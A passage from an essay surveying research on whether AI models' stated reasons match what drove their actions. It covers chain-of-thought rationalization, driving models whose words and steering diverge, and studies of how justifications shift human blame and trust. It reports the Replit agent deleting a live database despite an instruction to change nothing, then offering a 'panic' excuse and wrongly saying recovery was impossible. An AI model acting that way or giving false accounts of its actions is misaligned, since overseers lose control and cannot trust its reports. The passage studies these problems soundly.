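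Yang and colleagues found self-disagreement in more than 30% of the cases they examined for the two smallest models, and they call post-hoc rationalization widespread in all eight models. They scored only cases in which a model had already changed its answer under a cue or a change of setting, and they used a language model to do the scoring, so these are not rates for ordinary use. They also group the three mismatches as "scheming", which is too strong. A 0.6-billion-parameter model that arrives at 70 and then writes 777 is more likely to have lost track of its result.

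When they told two of the models to answer within a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), the models cut their reasoning much more than their replies. The chain of thought shrank from 78% of the output to 33% in Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 37% in Qwen3-4B, and withholding rose. Anyone running agents has a reason to cap their output, because each token costs money and takes time, but the cap appears to shorten mainly the part of the record most likely to contain the real reason.

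One part of the benchmark uses an existing test that asks a model for its opinion on some matter and separately asks what it would do. On a scale where 0 means that the two agree as often as repeated answers to the same question would, the eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.41. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, although they did better on nearly everything else in the benchmark. The test covers only what models say they would do in hypothetical situations, but if a model's stated values predict its stated choices this poorly, a justification that appeals to those values is weak evidence about why it chose as it did.

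### Arithmetic, from the inside

Comparing a model's chain of thought with its reply only compares two written accounts. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the model's internal computation. They traced which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active, and how they influenced one another, as the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, and another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

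The model did not use the schoolbook method it described, although that method is correct and does give 95. Presumably it learnt to describe addition from people's descriptions, and learnt to add by whatever internal means gave the right digits. Similarly, the Frogger explainer learnt to talk like a player without access to the agent's values. Nobody had planted a misleading hint, and the true answer would have embarrassed no one, so learning the two skills separately is enough to produce the mismatch without any motive to conceal.

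The study covers one model and a simple sum. The researchers traced the computation in a simplified stand-in for the model, then checked their findings by altering features in the model itself. The study shows that a stated reason can differ from the computation behind an answer, in a case where that computation is unusually easy to follow. Deciding whether to delete a file or enter a ward involves far more than two pathways, and researchers are much less likely to find them all.

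### When asking for a reason changes the choice

All of these experiments treat the decision as fixed and test whether the account matches it. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, found that asking for the account can change the decision. They tested whether language models can stand in for residents in surveys about affordable housing. A model received a profile, such as a Republican who rents, and said whether that person would support a development and whether they would vote for it, first if it were two miles from home and then if it were an eighth of a mile away. Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice and then a short explanation, and a short explanation and then the choice. The four questions per set gave 360 comparisons for each model and format.

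| Model | Choices that differed from the choice-only run when the explanation came after | Choices that differed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation written after a choice cannot have influenced it, so the middle column roughly shows how much the answers vary anyway. Putting the explanation first clearly made a difference for Qwen and Gemma. For Phi-4, ordinary variation could account for all but about nine percentage points of the 29.7%. Gemma's support for the housing fell by about a third of a point on a four-point scale, and Qwen's fell by half as much. Phi-4's changes went in both directions and cancelled out.

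Explanations written before the choice also emphasized different factors. Qwen and Phi-4 mentioned distance 32 and 34 percentage points more often, respectively, when they explained first than when they explained a choice already made. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the explanations changed the choices, and they decline to conclude that writing about distance made Qwen and Gemma favor nearby housing less.

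These were survey answers on behalf of imaginary people, and nobody gave human respondents the same three formats for comparison. For agents, the lesson is mainly about how to ask for reasons. Suppose an engineer wants to know why an agent that normally acts without comment keeps choosing a certain supplier. If she has it write its reasons before choosing, it may make a different choice and give a sincere-looking account of that one. If she asks afterwards, the account will be about the choice she wanted to understand, but it will have played no part in that choice.

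### Driving models that say one thing and steer another

For machines that move, the best evidence concerns vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The simplest test is whether a model's movements match its words. Foutter and colleagues, whose Pinocchio critic rewards a driving model for consistent reasoning, ran this test on about 20,000 recorded scenes from German roads. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each planned path carried out the justification written before it. After ordinary training on expert examples, the path did so in 43.2% of scenes. Training for more accurate paths raised this to 59.1%, and training with the critic raised it to 71.1%. On a smaller sample, Gemini's verdicts had matched those of most human annotators in 83 of 94 cases, so some of the mismatches will be Gemini's errors, but surely not most of them.

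Foutter and colleagues also had an image generator add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 scenes. In a scene with a cyclist added to the road, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5, a leading open driving model, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. Across all 66 scenes, the model trained with the critic planned a suitable path in about 21 (31.8%), but in only about 5 (7.6%) did it also give reasoning that recognized the hazard and accounted for the manoeuvre. Alpamayo-1.5 got both right in about 3. The critic's 1.6-fold advantage on altered scenes therefore rests on about two scenes, too few to show that it changed how the model decides. None of the models had trained on generated images, and the researchers treat the scores as a rough signal.

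A driving model's planned path may match its stated reasoning even if the model derived the path directly from the images, so researchers also have to test what happens when they alter or remove the reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a study of driving models built around a dataset called DriveMind, reports that removing the reasoning made the plans only slightly worse, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and navigation route made them much worse. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and plays little or no part in the planning.

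Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, at first seem to have found the opposite. Working for the carmaker Li Auto, they tested a model that writes its reasoning before giving either a navigation command, such as a direction to turn, or a path towards a target. They scored the commands with F1, which combines the share of correct commands the model finds with the share of its commands that are correct. When they kept the images the same but replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that didn't fit the scene, the score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they reversed only the direction words in the model's own reasoning, it fell to 16.80%. They conclude that the reasoning actively controls the decision.

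For commands, it evidently does. But the same mismatched text moved the average error of the path only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and inverting the directions moved it to 1.88. Lin and colleagues have a measure that brings out the contrast:

c = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃)

Here d is the correct decision, v the images, p the instructions, r the model's reasoning and r̃ the same reasoning with its content blanked out. The average was 1.81 for commands, so (taking natural logarithms) the reasoning made the correct command about six times as likely. For paths it was 0.09, a factor of about 1.1. The reasoning therefore affected the choice of command word much more than the path, and the result for movement agrees with *More Than Meets the Eye?*.

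Even for commands, the result is limited evidence about reasons. A trace that ends "so turn left" contains the command, and a model could copy it while ignoring everything that came before. Lin and colleagues argue that inverting the directions rules out a response to surface wording, and that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning. That may well be right, but a justification gives the grounds for a conclusion, and the model could follow the conclusion without those grounds having any effect. If the trace says "a pedestrian is crossing, so stop", one could test this by changing the pedestrian and leaving "stop" alone, or the reverse, and seeing which of them the car follows.

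Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, training the model to decide first and explain afterwards. The command score rose to 74.50%, slightly better than with reasoning first (72.14%) or with no reasoning at all (73.49%). They recommend this order for capable models because, they argue, learning to explain improves the model's perception, while the explanation itself interferes with acting. If other developers get the same result, they will have a commercial reason to build machines that always explain after deciding. Those explanations could still be accurate, but engineers could no longer try to make them accurate by having the machine act on what it writes. The driving data are Li Auto's own, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

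In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know what ought to matter when driving. They sort the things in a street scene by their effect on the car. At a junction, a green light is active because the car is proceeding in response to it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because she would matter if she stepped out. A parked car on the far side is a distractor. From 850 scenes they made 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and 1,000 reference paths for altered situations, such as the same junction with a red light. They tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing.

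Models that did well on the questions did not tend to drive better in the altered situations. When told that something in the scene was different, most models either over-reacted or planned the path they would have taken anyway. The study tested so few models that it could easily have missed a modest relationship, and a language model drafted the scene descriptions, nearly half of which human reviewers had to correct. The questions also ask about the scene in general, not about why the model itself acted. They still bear on justification, because a driving model that can correctly explain why a red light requires stopping may have no tendency to stop when told the light is red, while a passenger who hears the explanation would naturally assume that the model tends to stop.

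Outside driving, there is little evidence on whether a robot's stated reasoning causes its movements. Lin and colleagues ran OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, on 90 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 62.0% of the time without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning before each action and 69.2% with an explanation after each action. A robot arm can therefore perform well when its explanations cannot have influenced its movements, but these results don't show whether the explanations were true. The driving studies are also recent, and they mostly have models plan a path for a recorded scene without driving it. The reasons they examine concern things like obstacles and traffic lights. None of them has a machine break a rule that people care about and then explain itself to someone who objects.

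### "Panicked"

A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent replied that it had seen database queries come back empty, had panicked, and had run the commands without permission. He posted the exchange, and news outlets around the world repeated the word "panicked". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced changes to separate the agent's test work from live data.

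In Austin's terms this was an excuse. A junior engineer might offer the same one, which is a reason for caution. By then the conversation included an instruction to change nothing, the deletion of a database and an angry customer, and a confession of panic is a likely continuation of such a text whatever led to the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and succeeded. Although that error was about the database rather than the agent's motives, the agent made the claim in the same conversation as the excuse and with the same assurance.

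The excuse has two parts, empty queries and panic, and the first is easier to check. Replit's logs should show whether the queries came back empty. An engineer could also restore the system to its state just before the deletion, rerun the agent many times with the queries returning normal results, and see whether it still deleted the database. If it did, the empty queries were not the reason. No such test of the Replit agent seems to have been published. It isn't clear what "panic" would refer to in the software, so there is nothing definite to look for in the logs.

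## How a justification changes blame and trust

Lemkin lost his database whatever the reason, but the agent's explanation can make the loss sound like a lapse, if it says it panicked, or a decision, if it defends its commands. People blame lapses and decisions differently, and they adjust their blame to the account they hear. Experiments suggest that they do something similar with robots. Whether the account is true can affect their blame only if they have a way to check it.

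### The steps that lead to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the questions that people answer before they blame someone. It treats blame as a judgement of an agent rather than of an act. People can call an act wrong without giving grounds, but anyone who blames a person has to be able to say what he did to deserve it. The answers to the questions supply those grounds, so an accused person who can change one of the answers weakens the case for blaming him.

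Blame begins when people notice that an event has violated a norm. They then ask whether an agent caused it. If none did, they may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. The norm must also apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants can't do this, so people blame them far less or not at all. Once people have found such an agent, they ask whether it caused the event intentionally. For familiar kinds of behaviour, they can answer within a few hundred milliseconds.

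If people think the agent acted intentionally, they consider its reasons. They blame it less if it wanted to serve some greater good or believed it was under attack, and more if its aims were selfish or vengeful. If they think it did not act intentionally, it had no reasons for bringing about the event, so they ask whether it should have prevented the event and then whether it could have. They blame it only if they answer yes to both.

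Malle and colleagues present this order as a default with exceptions. Someone who hears of a school shooting, for example, settles most of the questions at once. As of 2014, good evidence supported several individual steps, especially the claim that people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones. There was little direct evidence about the obligation to prevent an event, and the only tests of the whole sequence came from the theorists' own laboratory. They built the theory on how people judge other people, so applying it to robots requires separate evidence.

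People consider a justification when they weigh an agent's reasons for an intentional act, and an excuse when they ask whether the agent should and could have prevented an unintentional event. For example, a driver who has hit the car beside him offers a justification if he says he was trying not to hit a little girl in the crossing, and an excuse if he says the other car was in his blind spot. Saying only "I didn't mean to" rarely reduces the blame much, because the other driver will then ask why he wasn't looking.

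This division mostly agrees with Austin's, but the two can differ when someone commits a crime because another person has threatened her life. Austin was unsure how to classify a plea of having no choice. Malle and colleagues classify it as a justification, because she acted intentionally and did what any reasonable person would have done.

Justifying an act concedes that it was intentional, which can increase the blame if the listener had thought it was an accident. The reason must also be strong enough for the harm. Killing someone, for example, requires a reason like self-defence. A mistaken belief can justify an act if the belief was reasonable, so a person who hits a supposed attacker may escape blame even if the man was only reaching for his phone. This allowance doesn't help the hospital robot, because it applies only when the person acted on the belief. What the robot said about the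 medicine was true, but it wasn't why the robot acted.

Suppose the robot's planner uses distance and battery level, and nobody has given it the ward's rest hours. The nurse goes through the steps as follows, first believing what the robot told her and then knowing the real cause.

| Question | If she believes that the medicine was urgent | If she knows about the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Did an event violate a norm? | Yes, a robot entered a closed ward | Yes, a robot entered a closed ward |
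| Did an agent cause it? | Yes, the robot | Yes, the robot, following its planner's route |
| Was the violation intentional? | Yes, the robot broke the rule for a patient's sake | No, it chose the route, but the rule had no place in the choice |
| What does she ask next? | Was the reason good enough? | Who should have prevented this, and who could have? |
| Whom does she blame? | The robot a little, or nobody | Probably whoever set up the planner or forgot to charge the robot |

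In the middle column, the nurse weighs urgent medicine against the patients' sleep. She may decide that sleep mattered more and blame the robot somewhat, but she has no reason to ask anything else. In the last column, the robot could not have followed the rule because its planner lacked it, so her questions lead to the technician who loaded the map and the staff who look after the charger. The false justification shields them from blame, because she stops asking before she reaches anyone who could prevent a repetition. She might instead treat saving power as the robot's own reason for breaking the rule, and a poor one, in which case the false justification spares the robot some blame.

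### Justifications compared with plain explanations

The most direct evidence on robots comes from Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They argue that because norms conflict, some of the people around a robot will disapprove whichever norm it follows. In three experiments with a total of 3,596 participants, they compared justifications with explanations that leave out the norms and values the action upheld.

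Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when the robot's action went directly against the participant's moral view. Phillips and Malle report replicating the effect and extending it beyond the original case.

The care robot that could not reach its supervisor illustrates the difference, though the example comes from Malle's earlier work with Scheutz, not these experiments. Suppose the robot gave the painkiller without permission. It could explain that the patient had asked for the drug and that the connection was down. To justify giving it, the robot would add that relieving severe pain mattered more than waiting for permission nobody was there to give. A supervisor who thinks the permission rule has no exceptions will still think the robot did wrong. But she now has some evidence that it considers both obligations,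 and she may trust it with other decisions more than she would a robot that only reports what happened.

Phillips and Malle similarly conclude that people blame the robot for the violation while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. This would explain how trust can recover while the disagreement remains. It would also make a false justification more damaging than a misunderstanding about one incident, because the listener treats the justification as an example of how the robot decides. If a separate component wrote it, she learns only how that component writes. A nurse who has heard the justification about urgent medicine, for example, will wrongly expect the robot to stay out of the closed ward when it is carrying routine supplies.

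The finding concerns two kinds of account and doesn't show whether a true justification works better than a false one. A participant who can't look inside the robot gets the same words in either case and would presumably give the same ratings. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants a reason to doubt the account, such as a log that contradicts it, and then ask them again about blame and trust. Without such a test, nobody can cite the restored trust as a sign that the robot deserves it.

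The result also suggests, uncomfortably, that a developer could preserve some of people's trust in a robot that breaks a norm by adding sentences about values to its answers, without changing its decisions. Phillips and Malle recommend that autonomous agents use justifications, but they also want robots to be aware of a community's norms and follow them. A robot that did so would have real grounds to report. However, writing the sentences is much easier than building a robot that decides by norms.

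### One explosion, two accounts

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues gave people two different accounts of the same kind of event. The participants were 44 students, nearly all Dutch, who played two military scouting missions in a video-game environment. An on-screen partner led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. It first announced that they had avoided an explosive. A little later, another one went off a few metres ahead, startling the students but doing no harm.

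The students rated the partner, resumed walking, and then heard its account. In one mission it admitted that it had advised them incorrectly and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had advised the quickest route because they had to keep moving and were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had put them in danger. Every student heard both accounts, and the researchers varied the order.

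The ratings, from 1 to 5, covered the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in the student's best interest) and its integrity (whether it kept to acceptable principles, such as honesty).

| Account | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
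| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the weak sensor is an excuse and citing the need for speed is a justification, and the excuse worked much better in this study. It raised the ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence, although the researchers had expected that admitting failure would lower the ability rating. The justification raised only the ability rating. It barely changed integrity and lowered benevolence below its level after the explosion. Students also liked the partner less after hearing that it had taken the risk on purpose, but they did not think it was less intelligent. Their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two accounts.

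This result need not conflict with Phillips and Malle's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Phillips and Malle compared justifications with plain explanations, for a robot that had to choose which of two norms to break. Kox and colleagues compared a justification with an excuse, for an explosion that might well have been an accident. The students probably assumed that the partner had missed the explosive. When it told them that it had chosen the risk, it turned an apparent accident into what the theory of blame treats as an intentional act, and it gave a weak reason for endangering the person it was talking to. Neither study tested this directly, but a justification may help when the listener already knows that the act was deliberate and do harm when she doesn't.

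The two accounts also differed in more than the kind of defence. Kox and colleagues suggest that "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology, which the choice account lacked. The partner never stayed silent, so part of the recovery after the error account may have come from walking on without another explosion. That can't explain the difference between the two accounts' effects, because the students walked on in both missions.

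Neither account was true. The robot had no weak sensor and had not weighed speed against safety. An experimenter in the next room steered the partner and followed a script, while the students in the robot group believed that the robot was acting by itself. Scripted accounts are normal in such experiments. Because the event was the same under both accounts, the difference in ratings came from the account, not from anything the robot had done.

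Kox and colleagues argue that accounts like these may help people calibrate their trust, because teammates need to know a partner's limits and priorities. That requires the accounts to be accurate. Given these figures, however, a designer who only wanted to restore trust would have the robot blame its sensor for a risk it took on purpose. Designers therefore have an incentive to program false excuses as well as false justifications, and the incentive may be stronger for excuses when a robot has put its own teammate in danger.

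The students responded to the human and the robot in much the same way. The researchers had expected a difference, partly because Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If that held generally, a robot's reasons would matter little, whether true or false. In this study, intentions mattered for both partners. But each group had only 22 students, and both partners were figures on a screen who could talk but not listen, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

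### Other attempts to repair trust

Researchers call a robot's efforts to win back lost trust "trust repair". *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the findings on it as mixed and lists factors that might explain the differences, including the timing of the repair, the number and severity of the violations, and how humanlike the robot is. According to the paper, apologies are thought to work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing the listener. If explanations do work that way, a false one restores trust by misinforming the listener.

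*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, a study from Utrecht, compared five responses to a robot's violation: apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. The violation was either moral or a failure of performance. Compensation worked best. An offer to make up for the harm has an advantage over an account of the robot's motives because the person can see whether the robot follows through.

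A later laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?* by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, kept three of the responses. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or had acted without integrity. Lapses of integrity did more damage to people's trust in the robot's morals, while lapses of competence affected their trust in its performance. A robot that justifies a shortcut through a ward is defending a breach of a rule, so it needs to restore people's trust in its morals, which the justification in the explosion study failed to do.

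Pointing to an external cause can sometimes help a robot regain trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, in which a robot regained the most trust by attributing its failure to external factors and the least by attributing it to a lack of integrity. The students who forgave the weak sensor seem to have reacted similarly. Perhaps people will accept a cause that the robot could not control but dislike a robot that refuses any share of the blame. This is only a guess, because the studies used different tasks and wordings.

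Two other results in the same review suggest limits to what an account can do after the event. Esterwood and Robert had a robot violate trust several times, and no repair strategy they tried fully restored it, although the next violation may have come too soon for trust to recover. Robinette and colleagues staged a simulated emergency and found that fewer people followed a robot out of the building if it had tried to repair trust right after its violation than if it did so during the emergency. If the hospital robot cuts through the ward whenever its battery is low, its answer about urgent medicine will probably lose its effect after a while, even on a nurse who never learns that it is false.

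*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found almost no effect from how a robot justified its behaviour. The robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways: as advancing itself, as helping others, as good, as logical or as normal. Among participants who watched the robot on video, the explanation made no significant difference to moral judgements or trust. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible if it called its behaviour normal, but only when the behaviour touched on freedom and oppression. Researchers who make many comparisons will usually find one or two such differences by chance, so this result needs to be replicated.

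The null result casts some doubt on the view that a robot can regain people's approval by explaining itself, since two of the five framings, the good and the normal, appeal to values or norms. It may still be compatible with the findings on justifications, because explaining an action in terms of what is normal differs from telling the listener which of two conflicting norms the robot put first, and why. Phillips and Malle also averaged about 1,200 participants per experiment, enough to detect an effect that would be modest in practice. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that a justification can reduce disapproval of a robot in some circumstances, but researchers have not yet clearly established which ones.

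### Who gets the blame

A listener who accepts a machine's account and blames the machine less may shift that blame to its developer or user, or may drop it. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) examined how people divide blame among these parties when an AI system's decision harms someone. Participants were free to interpret "blame" in their own way.

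In the first study, simple explanations that the system gave after its decision had no effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. A plainly discriminatory explanation, which cited something like race or gender, increased blame for the developers and users but not for the system.

The later studies tested what does influence blame. How fair participants thought the decision was mostly affected how much they blamed developers, while how harmful they thought it was had more effect on blame for users. Neither made much difference to blame for the machine, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the people, and the others did not blame it. This last finding is less secure than the rest because the third study failed to change how autonomous the system seemed to participants. The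 evidence for it is an association in the data and the reasons participants wrote down.

These participants disagreed about whether the agent can be blamed at all, which is an early step in the theory of blame. Some philosophers argue that machines understand too little about norms and harm for blame to be appropriate. Others see blame as a social practice that people can extend to machines if doing so is useful. A listener who thinks a robot can be blamed may blame it less after hearing a good reason. A listener who doesn't will probably take the justification, if she believes it, as evidence about the people who built the robot and what they designed it to prioritize.

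Critics have worried that machines will absorb blame that belongs to people. Lima and colleagues found little sign of this with plain explanations, since participants blamed developers and users heavily whether or not the system explained itself. But they cite an earlier study in which users were blamed less when the machine explained its mistake. Neither study tested a machine that defends its action by appealing to a norm, as the hospital robot did, so that kind of answer may still shift blame away from people.

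The result for discriminatory explanations points to a conflict of interest. When a system gives a discriminatory reason for a decision, the blame falls on its developers and users, who can also change its explanations. If that reason is the true one, a developer can avoid blame by correcting the decision or by having the system give a more respectable reason. The second is usually easier, and given the evidence about fluent explainers, it may happen without anyone planning it.

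The students in the explosion study moved some of the blame to the partner's sensor. When asked about the partner's knowledge and decisions, some of them treated the sensor as separate from the partner. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." They seem to have pictured a competent decision maker with faulty equipment, although a robot's sensors are as much a part of it as its software. For a real robot, the inquiry could go on to whoever chose the sensor or failed to test it. If an excuse that names a part is true, an investigator at least knows where to look. Starship's mapping error, for example, led to a change in the company's software.

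A justification gives an investigator less to work with, because a listener who accepts it in full concludes that nothing went wrong. If the shortcut was right, neither the robot nor the people who made and ran it deserve blame. The Replit deletion and the blocked kerb ramp did enough damage, or drew enough publicity, for the companies to respond. A robot passing through a quiet ward attracts no such attention. A nurse who accepts that the medicine was urgent has no reason to complain, so the manufacturer has no reason to check how its planner treats a low battery.

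## Why people accept justifications that are not true

It is reasonable for the nurse to believe that the robot went through her ward because of urgent medicine. The reasons people give for their actions are often true, so a stated reason usually counts as evidence. The evidence is stronger the more likely the agent is to give that reason when it is true than when it is false. If the agent would give the same reason either way, the listener learns nothing from it about whether it is true.

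### What a justification is worth

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two robots have each broken rules 200 times, 100 times for a good reason and 100 times for a bad one. The first robot's answers are tied to its decision process, though imperfectly. It offers a justification in 95 of the good cases and 20 of the bad ones. The second is a fluent rationalizer, which offers one in 95 of the good cases and 90 of the bad ones. If G means that the robot acted on a good reason and J that it offered a justification, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

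P(G | J) = P(J | G) · P(G) / [P(J | G) · P(G) + P(J | not G) · P(not G)]

| | Robot tied to its decision process | Fluent rationalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications in the 100 good cases | 95 | 95 |
| Justifications in the 100 bad cases | 20 | 90 |
| Chance of a good reason, given a justification | 95/115, or 83% | 95/185, or 51% |
| Chance of a good reason, given no justification | 5/85, or 6% | 5/15, or 33% |

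A listener who starts with even odds should raise her belief to about 83% when the first robot justifies itself, but only to about 51% when the second does. If she treats the second robot like the first, she will be overconfident by about 31 percentage points. When the first robot offers no justification, its reason was nearly always bad.

Calibrated acceptance means believing a justification as strongly as the evidence for it warrants. This is difficult here because both robots use the same words, and the nurse can't tell from a single answer whether the rate in bad cases is 20 or 90. To estimate that rate, she would need a set of cases in which she knew from another source that the reason was bad.

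A person can also be right to believe a rationalizer. If 90% of a robot's violations have good reasons, hearing its justification for a particular violation raises the probability that it had a good reason only to about 90.5%. The person's confidence is then reasonable, but it comes almost entirely from the robot's record rather than from what the robot said.

Checking whether an account is plausible catches only some false ones. The nurse can dismiss a claim about urgent medicine if the robot's tray is empty. But a component that picks the most plausible account available has already discarded the ones she could dismiss, so the false accounts she hears sound about as plausible as the true ones.

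### Empty reasons at a copying machine

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere form of a reason comes from a university library in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine, and others heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

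| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Informative reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour habitually agree if the request includes a reason, but consider the reason itself when agreeing would inconvenience them. Popular accounts often omit the second part and report that any reason works.

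The evidence is weak even for the first half, because each figure in the table comes from only 15 to 25 people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman pooled the results for small and large favours. He found that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of about 11 points, so the effect could easily be zero. For small favours alone the rise is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but that is one of several comparisons the researchers could have singled out. Valerie Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), failed to reproduce the result in two studies at copying machines. In another study, she found that people agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was feeling sick, so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied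 that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

The column for the informative reason may be more relevant to robots. The experimenters were reading from a script, so their claim to be in a rush was presumably false. People who paid attention to that reason and acted on it had no way to find this out. The hospital robot's answer works the same way, since it still seems plausible when the nurse thinks about it and so doesn't rely on her inattention.

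*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of empty explanations on people's trust in software. Thirty people with a background in information technology used an app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The first group got no explanations. The second got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Two of the ten people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and all ten in the third. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the first group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

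With only ten people per group, this result is only suggestive. The empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people to choose the salad. The researchers had built a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm, so the explanations they call real, which earned the most trust, described calculations that never took place.

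### What sounds right coming from a robot

An explanation sometimes leads people to trust one part of a robot when much of the robot's success depends on another part. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. Its planner had learnt from human demonstrations which sequences of actions open a bottle. Its touch component used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict what a person would do next. The robot did best with both. Neither component alone was reliably better across all five bottles, though the touch component did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complicated lock.

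The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once, and asked how much they trusted its ability to open a bottle. Participants who also watched the planner's steps on a panel as the robot worked gave higher ratings than those who saw only the video, whether or not the panel also displayed the forces. Displaying the forces alone made no significant difference. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the planner's display evokes "a sense that the robot actively makes rational decisions". The robot was equally capable in every group, so the extra trust came from how its workings were shown.

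Reading a short text at the end of each video did not raise a fifth group's trust either. This counts against the idea that any fluent account given afterwards will persuade people. But the text only listed key actions, such as pushing and twisting the cap three times, and gave no purpose or value that might have appealed to people. The question was also about the robot's competence, and people may respond differently when deciding whether to approve of what a robot did.

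A study of suspicion comes closer to moral judgement. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) examines phantom costs, the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an offer. In the study, 292 Americans imagined that a person or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that it had been eating with friends and had cookies left over. Participants rated the plausibility of this story from 1 to 7, giving it 5.45 on average for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The more plausible they found it, the fewer bad intentions they suspected, the more they trusted the speaker and the more readily they took the cookie.

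The participants who trusted the robot most tended to be those who found its story about eating cookies with friends believable, though it was false because robots don't do that. Lebrun and colleagues can't conclude that plausibility caused the trust, because they measured plausibility without varying it. They also measured it with a single question, asked after participants had decided about the cookie, so those who had already accepted may have judged the story more kindly to fit their decision.

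People believed an explanation from a person but were suspicious of the same words from a robot, whatever the direction of the effect. Designers who notice this will write accounts that suit what people expect of robots. A true account can fail to meet those expectations, as the Frogger agent's estimated values probably would.

### Fluent explanations and over-reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on an AI system without adequately verifying, supervising or critically evaluating it. Most experiments on over-reliance use questions with right and wrong answers. They test whether an explanation helps people judge if an answer is right, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them judge if a reason is true.

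*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) does both to some extent. High-school graduates, in five groups of 25, saw questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam along with a language model's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
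|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
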